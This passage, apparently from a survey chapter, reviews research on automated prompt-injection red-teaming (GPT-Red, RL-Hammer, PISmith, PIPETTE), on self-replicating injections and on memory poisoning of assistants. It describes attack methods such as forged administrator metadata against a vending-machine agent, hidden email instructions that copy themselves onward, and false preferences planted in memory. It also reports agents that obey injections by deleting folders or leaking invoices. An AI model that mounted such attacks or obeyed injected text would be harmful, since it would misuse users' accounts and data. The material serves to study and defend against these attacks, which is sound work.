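Self-play also improved the attacker. Later versions were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the target. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well against the target it had practised on but worse against others. It was also more likely to suffer mode collapse, repeating one kind of attack. They give no figures for this comparison.

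In early self-play runs with a single target, the attacker still often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was learning too. Adding many targets, especially ones that were robust in different ways, remedied this. An attack that works on one target may fail on the next, so the attacker does better if it first probes each target for its particular weakness.

To check for this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker had tailored them. That explanation is reasonable, but selection could also produce some of the same pattern. An attacker that tries many drafts and keeps the one that works will sometimes keep one that worked by luck, which would tend to do worse on any later run.

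### Results against earlier models

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers using scenarios from the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge, a public competition in which people wrote injections against AI agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI recreated the scenarios internally, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

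Training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. With the defender_model tool it did much better, though still not as well as GPT-Red. GPT-Red's lead over the human testers doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, who found that human competitors beat an automated search. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of people succeeded, whereas Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

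GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent built by Andon Labs runs the machine, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise in. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine by inventing metadata that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says tests of new safeguards are under way.

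This is a single case, and few outsiders would have such a close simulation to practise on. But it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live agent, and that the damage can include unauthorised actions as well as leaks.

In a third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could do the ten tasks in any order and apply what it had learned on one task to the next. Over three runs, the two attackers made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

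### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red in self-play against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which was not one of its self-play opponents. OpenAI had done the same with weaker predecessors of GPT-Red for several earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset from each type of task, along with all agentic coding tasks, in which the agent edits files and runs programs. The table gives the main results.

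| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Could the attacker adjust them to GPT-5.6? | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 99.95% |
| Scenarios from the 2025 challenge | GPT-Red | Yes | Over 96% |
| Original attacks from the 2025 challenge | Human competitors | No | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Imitations of the target's own reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | No | 95.9% |
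| Strong attacks, withheld datasets and agentic coding | Earlier successful attacks | No | From just over 50% to 89% |

These percentages measure different things. The last row has the lowest figures even though its attacks could not adapt, because OpenAI filled those tests with attacks that had already succeeded against other models. The rows for GPT-Red's own attacks count all its attempts, including failures. Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous tasks and faulty grading sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so the true share of successful attacks in the last row may be somewhat lower than it appears.

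The 95.9% figure covers a single kind of attack, in which the attacker writes text that resembles the target's private reasoning and the target continues as if it had already decided to obey. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. But an early version of GPT-Red had discovered the method before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, so the test shows that training can fix a known weakness, but it doesn't show how the model would handle an unknown one. The perfect score against human attacks has a similar limit, because those attacks are now fixed prompts that nobody could revise after seeing GPT-5.6's replies.

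The result on the challenge scenarios is more informative, because GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.6 and still succeeded in under 4% of attempts. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the other protections in its products, so the rate in actual use should be lower. But this rate is an average for single attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. The true number of attempts needed is probably higher, but a 4% success rate is still too high for an agent that reads thousands of untrusted messages.

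The larger source of uncertainty is that GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had never been trained against GPT-5.6. The Go programs also looked safe in this situation, until researchers trained new attackers that beat them. Wallace and colleagues do not report the equivalent test for GPT-5.6, which would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished model. Their figures measure how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that helped train it, and a new attacker could do better.

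OpenAI says that it also tested whether GPT-5.6 refuses more legitimate work, and that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Self-play in academic research

Self-play systems for language models existed before GPT-Red, but they were much smaller. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. In their system, Self-RedTeam, the model disguises a harmful or harmless request, then answers the disguised version. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus for keeping the request's original intent.

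Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simpler version of this game. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score r between −1 and 1, the defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. A plain refusal scores 0. The defender could refuse everything, so the best score it can guarantee itself, v, is at least 0:

v = max_π min_y r(y, π(y)) ≥ 0

where y is the attacker's prompt and π(y) is the defender's answer. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the attacker already uses the prompts that produce the lowest scores. Every other prompt must score at least as well, so r(y, π(y)) ≥ 0 for all y. If a score below 0 means "unsafe", the defender is safe against every possible prompt.

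The proof is sound, but the result is weaker than it seems. It counts anything the judge scores at 0 or above as safe, including the judge's mistakes. A model that refuses everything also satisfies the inequality. Most importantly, the theorem applies only if training reaches the equilibrium, and nothing guarantees that it will. The cyclic attack showed that KataGo was still far from an equilibrium after millions of games against itself.

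Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed. They compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. The "extra chat training" in the table is ordinary supervised training on conversations, which keeps the model useful. The attacks and the harmless requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised prompts.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
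|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks, extra chat training | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play, extra chat training | 24.0% | 80.6% |

The paper's summary reports a 65.5% improvement on this benchmark, but that figure compares a model trained by self-play and given extra chat training with one trained on fixed attacks without the extra training. Self-play reduces successful attacks by 44% when both models have the extra training and by 23% when neither does. It also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, so part of the gain comes from greater caution. In both comparisons, though, successful attacks fall by more than answers to harmless requests do.

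In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained the attacker and target as separate models, switching between them every ten steps. The target, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on a mix of attacks and harmless requests, and was rewarded for being helpful on the harmless ones. After training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters, it gave harmful answers to 4.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 18.8%, and to 21.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, down from 85.9%. Its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but it answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8% compared with 99.2% before.

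A target trained against an attacker with seven billion parameters was less robust, and 31.7% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against it. This supports OpenAI's view that training against stronger attackers makes targets more robust. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that when both models start untrained, the target soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Skipping this step raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because they ran each version only three times and the results varied widely.

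The two groups disagree about whether self-play keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues report that self-play produced attacks 21.8% more diverse than training an attacker against a fixed target. The attacker with the fixed target eventually wrote about disinformation campaigns whatever request it had to disguise. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a few ways of framing a request even though its target kept learning. They tried two published remedies that keep the attacker's wording varied, but neither restored a variety of strategies.

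Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Self-RedTeam rewarded its attacker for preserving the intent of each request and had it plan each attack in private reasoning before writing it. Without that reasoning, the attacks were the least varied of all. OpenAI's experience with single targets is closer to that of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who suggest training against a pool of targets, as OpenAI did. A changing target evidently helps keep attacks varied but is not enough by itself.

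Both academic groups tested their finished targets on fixed collections of prompts, not against new attackers trained to beat them.

### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the post describes injections that make an agent carry out an attacker's goal and copy the injection into something others will read, such as an email or a file. OpenAI compares them to computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

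In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly for a scheduling system. The reply therefore carries the same instructions to the recipient, whose assistant might also obey them. In a more harmful example, a false system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a new file.

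OpenAI found these attacks in simulated tasks in June and says it has seen no effects outside training and testing. In the published examples, one agent copies an injection, but no chain of agents passes it on. If n agents read a copy and each obeys it with probability p, that copy leads to n × p new ones on average, and the injection can keep spreading only if that number is above 1. If p were 4%, a figure invented for illustration, an email to one person would almost always end the chain, but a message in a channel that 30 agents read would lead to 1.2 new copies on average. Shared files and channels are therefore a greater risk than private replies.

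An attacker similar to GPT-Red but smaller, based on GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file attacks, according to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, found a longer attack that worked through a series of Slack messages. The targets were a model based on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 itself, so the examples don't show how GPT-5.6 would respond. OpenAI has added self-copying to GPT-Red's training goals and expects future models to resist it better.

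### Does the process reinforce itself?

Wallace and colleagues believe they have started a "flywheel" for safety, in which a stronger attacker makes the next model more robust, and the more robust model gives the next attacker better practice. There is good evidence that stronger attackers lead to more robust models. Self-play improved the targets in a controlled experiment, Microsoft's larger attacker produced a more robust target, and GPT-Red's success on the challenge scenarios fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. But the releases also differ in other ways, so GPT-Red and its forerunners may not explain the whole decline.

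The second half is less certain, because an attacker learns little from a target it almost never beats. GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 once in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, only about 3% of groups of 64 attempts would contain a success, and an attacker trained only on pass or fail would learn nothing from the rest. Indirect injections are better practice because they succeed 4% of the time, so about 93% of such groups would contain a success. OpenAI can also keep older targets in the pool, and the feedback on each draft gives GPT-Red more information than a final score. But progress could slow as models improve, and it would be hard to tell whether few weaknesses were left or the attacker had got stuck, as happened to several of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against Go programs.

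GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Some outside evidence on the last two comes from Feng and colleagues, whose multi-turn attacker often jailbroke GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because a jailbreak differs from an injection, but it does show that a model that is robust in the areas where GPT-Red trained most may not be robust in the others.

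All the results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 in this section come from OpenAI, which built both the attacker and the target and graded the tests. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which is a sensible precaution for a model trained to steal data. Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, but they can't repeat OpenAI's tests with the same attacker or train GPT-Red further to see whether GPT-5.6 would still resist it.

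## When more training attacks give a weaker defence

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had found. Hardening a model this way requires a good collection of attacks, and the attacker that finds the most doesn't always provide the best one. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that built TRACE) tested this on small models. In three of its four comparisons, the target was easier to hijack after training on attacks from the attacker that found more working injections than after training on the other attacker's.

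### RL-Hammer and PISmith

The comparisons used two published systems that train an attacker to write indirect prompt injections. Both use GRPO, but they handle the rarity of early successes differently.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, introduced RL-Hammer, which trains an attacker against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. An attack earns 1 if it works on both, α if it works only on the robust target, and 1 − α if it works only on the easy one, with α between 0 and 1. The attacker learns from the easy target first, and some of what it learns also works on the robust one. An attacker trained only against a small Llama model never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained against both models succeeded in 98% of cases. RL-Hammer also drops the KL penalty, which kept the attacker too close to its starting point.

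PISmith, the system built by Yin and colleagues, trains against the defended target alone. It multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) · (τ − r̄) / τ

where r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed and τ is a threshold. With γ_max at 5, a success counts almost five times as much when successes are very rare, and the extra weight disappears once r̄ reaches τ. PISmith also pays a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This bonus shrinks to a small base value as r̄ rises to τ. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, removing the entropy bonus cut PISmith's single-attempt success rate from 87% to 9%, and removing the extra weight cut it to 57%. RL-Hammer reached 48% in the same test.

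### The larger collection did worse

He and colleagues ran both systems on 560 simulated tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. They kept every injection that worked at any point in training, then trained the original target on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the target learned to imitate what it had done on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it acted for itself and earned

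r = U · (1 − V)

where U is 1 if it completed the user's task and V is 1 if it carried out the attacker's goal. It therefore scored only when it finished the task without obeying the attacker.

The researchers tested the retrained targets on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the speakers in a conversation. The other two are searches that revise an injection up to about 250 times per task. One is TAP, which explores a tree of rewrites, and the other is a version of the search that Nasr and colleagues used. The last two columns of the table show the highest success rate among the three attacks.

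| Target | Attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | Worst result, reinforcement learning | Worst result, supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

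With 40 tasks, each hijacked task adds 2.5 percentage points. The large gap, on Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, is 19 hijacked tasks versus 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. If the choice of collection made no difference and the results were independent, a gap as large as 19 to 11 would occur about one time in ten. The study is good evidence that a much larger collection does not necessarily give a better defence, but weaker evidence that it gives a worse one.

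The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose tasks where fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, because running the searches on all 420 of their AgentDojo test cases would have taken up to 209,160 runs per defence. So the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

After supervised training, Llama completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks when no attack was present, down from 40%. An agent that seldom finishes tasks is also hard to hijack, so its low hijacking rate may be due as much to this loss of ability as to resistance to attacks.

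### Many wordings, few techniques

He et al. attribute this to mode collapse. The hundredth use of a trick earns the same reward as the first, so an attacker might pretend on every task that the user's request is already finished, changing only the names and phrasing. A target trained on thousands of these injections therefore learns to resist only that trick.

Wen and colleagues had seen this in their own attacker, which often settled on a universal method, such as putting the same polite sentences before and after the attacker's instruction, whatever it was. They point out that anyone could discard the attacker and reuse the sentences. They tried four rewards for variety, based on wording or on overall meaning, but the attacker raised its scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness, since an attacker can choose its words more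 randomly without changing its approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that keeping the wording varied did not restore a variety of strategies.

To compare techniques directly, He and colleagues had a small language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then looked for a short set of basic techniques from which all the descriptions could be rebuilt, a method called dictionary learning:

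minimise ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

The columns of X are the descriptions, the 32 columns of D are the basic techniques, and Γ records how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises using many techniques at once. The weight α, which is unrelated to RL-Hammer's α, sets the strength of the second penalty.

For each new injection, the program finds the best-matching techniques in D, and a larger language model grades how fully they explain the injection. The grade, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the explainability score (ES). An injection that rewords a known technique should score near 1, and one that uses an unfamiliar technique should score near 0.

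The researchers built dictionaries from each attacker's successes at nine points in training and scored them on ChatInject attacks, which neither attacker had seen. If an attacker kept finding new techniques, each dictionary should have explained these attacks better than the last. Instead, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two points in training.

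This explains why extra attacks added little, but not why the larger collection might weaken the defence. In a training run of fixed length, repeats could crowd out rarer techniques. Removing the near-duplicates from PISmith's collection and training again would test this. The measure is also uncertain, because nobody has compared the grader's scores with human judgements. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

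### Rewarding new techniques

Their own system, PIPETTE, has one stage that trains an attacker and another that trains the target. The attacker earns the usual reward for success, a small one for following the required format, and a third for coverage:

r_cov = V · (1 − ES)

A successful injection with an ES of 0.9, meaning that known techniques explain it almost completely, gets a reward of only 0.1, while one with an ES of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed injection gets no reward, so the attacker can't get one by writing nonsense.

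Every 25 steps the program rebuilds the dictionary, adding successful injections that the old one explained poorly. It keeps the earlier entries because the attacker could return to an old trick if the dictionary dropped it. The program standardises each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards together. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the ordinary reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the coverage reward can still favour the attempt with the newest technique.

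A large collection of training attacks does not in itself weaken the defence. PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 injections, more than PISmith, but targets trained on them did best in all four setups. On Qwen3-4B, their worst results were 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised training. On Llama, they were 10.0% and 5.0%.

The coverage reward may not be the only reason for PIPETTE's better results. PIPETTE's attacker practised on twelve tasks per step and the other two on four, so over 250 steps it saw each task about five times on average, compared with about twice for the others. Its injections came from more tasks and apparently used more techniques. Its dictionary also explained the ChatInject attacks better, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77, but its training used the same kind of score. A fairer comparison would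 give all three attackers the same schedule, or run PIPETTE without the coverage reward.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor cites thousands of successful test attacks, buyers should ask how many were really the same one. Few developers publish this information. According to *AutoPI*, Google rewards new manipulation techniques when it tests Gemini 4 but has released no figures for coverage. OpenAI's remedy for GPT-Red is to train it against many different targets, which encourages variety but does not measure it.

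### Checking each action against the request

The second stage trains the target to reason through two checks before it acts. It first checks the latest tool result for any instruction or attempt to redirect it. It then checks whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. For example, a document may supply the account number for a payment the user requested, but it may not authorise a new payment. During training, another model grades whether the target made both checks.

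A single score for a whole task can't tell the target what it did wrong, because it gets zero both for obeying the injection and for giving up on the user's task. PIPETTE therefore also scores individual tokens. During training the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the program can compute how likely the target would be to write each token under two notes, one telling it to ignore the injection and one telling it to obey:

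r_token = log [ P(token | told to ignore) / P(token | told to obey) ]

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first note and 0.2 under the second, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes it more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.1. The program subtracts the average score, limits extreme values, and adds a small multiple of the result to the target's ordinary advantage. The notes exist only in training, so the finished agent has to recognise injections without them.

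The researchers added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, training on PIPETTE's collection throughout.

| Training | ChatInject succeeds | Tasks completed under ChatInject | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Score for the whole task only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the two checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

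Most of the protection came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the collected attacks. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work during an attack, raising completion by 11 points. The last column covers 97 tasks, so the rise from 61.86% to 64.95% means 63 completed tasks instead of 60. This is reasonable evidence that the training did little harm to normal work, but the difference is too small to show an improvement.

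### What a blocked attack can cost

Across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, injections succeeded against the full system 0.48% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama. The table compares the full system with other defences on Qwen3-4B. CaMeL has the agent write its plan before reading any untrusted text.

| Defence | Five fixed attacks, average success | ChatInject succeeds | Tasks completed under ChatInject | Tasks completed with no attack |
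|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| MELON | 3.86% | 5.95% | 23.81% | 54.64% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard blocked almost all ChatInject attacks, but the agent then completed only 16.19% of its tasks, about half as many as with no defence. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the email or table that the agent needs. The last column doesn't show this drop in completed tasks, so PromptGuard looks as good there as almost any other defence.

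Yin and colleagues measured a different loss, the drop in accuracy when there is no attack. They found that defences either kept this accuracy high but were broken by PISmith, or resisted better but lost much of the accuracy. PromptGuard's figures show that a defence can keep accuracy high without an attack and still fail users during one.

### The hard cases

He and colleagues ran both searches against the full system on three models. Before PIPETTE's training, the version based on Nasr and colleagues' search was the stronger attack on all three, and the table gives its results on the 40 selected tasks. GPT-OSS-20B already had a defence, because OpenAI had trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from more trusted sources take priority.

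| Target | No training defence | Earlier training defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | 92.5% (instruction hierarchy) | 10.0% |

The highest figure, 10%, is four tasks out of 40. With the protection, the Qwen3.6-27B agent completed fewer of the user's tasks during these attacks, 90.0% compared with 97.5% before the added training.

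These searches were fairly weak. The model that rewrote the injections had four billion parameters, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. It hijacked Meta-SecAlign-8B in only 12.5% of tasks, whereas PISmith, trained against that model, succeeded in 87% of single attempts on other benchmarks. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Meta-SecAlign-8B is poor at agent work and may follow an injection but fail to complete the attacker's goal. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect that 10% is the most a determined attacker could achieve.

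PIPETTE runs its two stages once, and He and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the hardened target. They suggest that such an attacker might succeed too rarely to learn anything. Rare successes are a problem for plain GRPO, but Yin and colleagues designed PISmith to learn from them, so running PISmith against a PIPETTE-trained agent would be a natural next test.

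## Assistants that remember: attacks stored in a user's memory

An injection against an agent without long-term memory can only affect the task in which the agent reads it, so the attacker needs a new injection for each later task. An assistant with long-term memory can save part of what it reads and act on it weeks later. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious content into that memory so that it affects later sessions.

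### What an assistant saves and when it reads it back

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, because the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time, disappears when the session ends. A memory system stores selected information outside the model and adds it to the context window of later sessions.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memories into facts, records of how past tasks turned out, and procedures to follow when a similar task comes up. It also identifies four ways an agent comes to save a memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing rule from its developer (such as to save anything important), or summarise the session when the context window fills up or the session closes. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure.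 An explicit instruction specifies what to save, but in the other three cases the model decides.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two formulas:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Before session t, the retrieval procedure ρ uses the user's new request x_t to search M_{t−1}, the memory as the previous session left it. It returns c_t, the entries that are added to the context window with the request. These are often a fixed number of entries closest in meaning to the request. After the session, the writing procedure U uses τ_t to update the memory, where τ_t is the record of everything that happened in the session, including any emails and web pages the agent read.

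The attacker can't change ρ or U, but can add text to τ_t. Suppose a café owner has an assistant that reads her email and places orders. An attacker who wants to send business to a supplier called Northgate emails her a routine-looking note about deliveries, which mentions in passing that the café now prefers Northgate for coffee beans. The assistant summarises the email and saves the preference. Three weeks later, when the owner asks it to reorder beans, it retrieves the saved preference and orders from Northgate.

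The assistant then saves a record of the order, so its memory now holds a false preference and a purchase that seems to confirm it. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the original entry survives, and propagation when the assistant creates new poisoned entries. Even if the owner finds and deletes the false preference, the record of the purchase may still influence the next order.

### What the attacker gains

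An attack stored in an assistant's memory can keep affecting later conversations, whereas an attack on a chatbot without memory ends when the conversation closes. In a hypothetical example, one malicious email in ten stores a false preference in an assistant's memory, and that preference then changes one in five of the owner's bean orders. Over 50 orders, each email changes 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1 order on average, provided nobody deletes the entry. If an assistant without memory obeyed one email in ten, each email would change 0.1 orders on average.

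Storing information in memory also hides where it came from. A model may be suspicious of an email from a stranger, but if text from that email is saved as a preference, it looks like something the user said. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems cannot reliably track the source of a memory entry, and the agent trusts what it retrieves.

The harm from a false memory depends on what the assistant knows and what it is allowed to do. A false preference leads a chatbot that only talks to give bad advice. An assistant with access to private files and an email account gives the attacker something to steal and a way to send it out. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this claim might leak every later invoice, rather than the single one that an agent without memory might leak.

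Persistence also has some advantages for the defender. A user or a program can find a stored entry later, whereas a one-off injection may leave little trace. A poisoned entry also does nothing until the assistant retrieves it and acts on it, so the attack can fail at several points.

Researchers have poisoned the memory of commercial assistants too. Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. In the Gemini case, from February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had Gemini summarise a document containing hidden instructions to save false facts about him, such as that he was 102 years old, once he gave an ordinary reply like "yes". Google rated the likelihood as low because an attacker would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document, and the impact as low because saved memories had little effect on a session.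 Gemini also notifies users when it saves a memory. Google's argument about impact was reasonable for a chatbot that mostly talked, but it is weaker for an assistant that sends email and places orders.

### MINJA and a fuller memory

Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory just by talking to it. Their attack, MINJA, suits agents whose memory several people share. The attacker asks plausible questions that contain a false premise, the agent saves the exchanges, and the saved records mislead it when somebody else asks a related question. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports average success rates of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the whole attack.

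In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite MINJA's claimed rates of over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets, and argue that these came from idealised conditions, with little in memory beforehand. They retested the attack on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions from electronic health records. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the attack and varied what was in memory at the start and how many entries the agent retrieved.

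| Memory at the start | Entries retrieved | Attack succeeds, GPT-4o-mini | Attack succeeds, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct entries | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| Six correct entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent retrieved three entries, having six correct entries in memory stopped nearly all the attacks, even though only two of the six were about the patient under attack. Doubling the number of planted entries from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving more entries helped the attacker because it also brought in lower-ranked poisoned ones. With six correct entries and four planted ones, an agent that retrieves ten entries sees practically everything in memory, so the 38% comes from a memory too small for retrieval to leave out the planted entries.

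Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that MINJA would struggle against a hospital's much larger memory. Their evidence is narrow, because all the attacks concerned one pair of patients and the agent chose memories by edit distance, the number of character changes that turn one text into another. Most current systems compare meanings instead. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on agents that do this, with 2,000 ordinary entries in memory, and its results point the same way. The attack succeeded 6% to 45% of the time when the agents stored text word for word, and 1% to 26% when the memory system extracted and rewrote what it saved.

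An attacker can design a poisoned entry to be retrieved even from a memory full of ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' attack searches for a trigger phrase that survives when the memory system rewrites what it saves, and that makes retrieval favour the poisoned entry. The phrase must then appear in a later request, perhaps in a document the user asks about. With one poisoned entry among 2,000, the attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of later requests containing the trigger, across three memory systems that rewrite entries. In one test, the agent still retrieved the poisoned entry more than 95% of the time when the memory held 7,000 ordinary ones.

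### Agents that save and retrieve more

A personal assistant usually has one user, so an outsider can't poison its memory by chatting with it, the way an attacker does in MINJA. The attacker has to go through something the assistant reads. Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. They used 3,240 cases in six hand-designed classes of attack. They counted a write as successful if the malicious instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. They then opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the stored entry affected the response.

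| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious entry saved | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Saved entry affects a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Both, calculated from the results for each class | about 5% | about 43% |

The whole attack worked about eight times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw, because the two differences multiply. Hermes has a looser rule for what to save and summarises its memory sooner. It also puts saved memories into every new session automatically, while OpenClaw reads them only when the model decides to search.

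Dash and colleagues conclude that saving and retrieving freely helps an agent with long tasks and makes it easier to poison. They measured the effect on poisoning but based the benefit for long tasks on what the designs are meant to do. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from how freely they save and retrieve. The retest of MINJA provides clearer evidence on retrieval, because Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues changed only the number of entries and the attack's success rate rose each time.

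The agents differed most on attacks without an explicit instruction. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of false statements written as ordinary facts, and Hermes saved 64.50%. The café owner's false preference is this kind of attack, because the email contains no instruction to remember anything.

### Poison in an inbox

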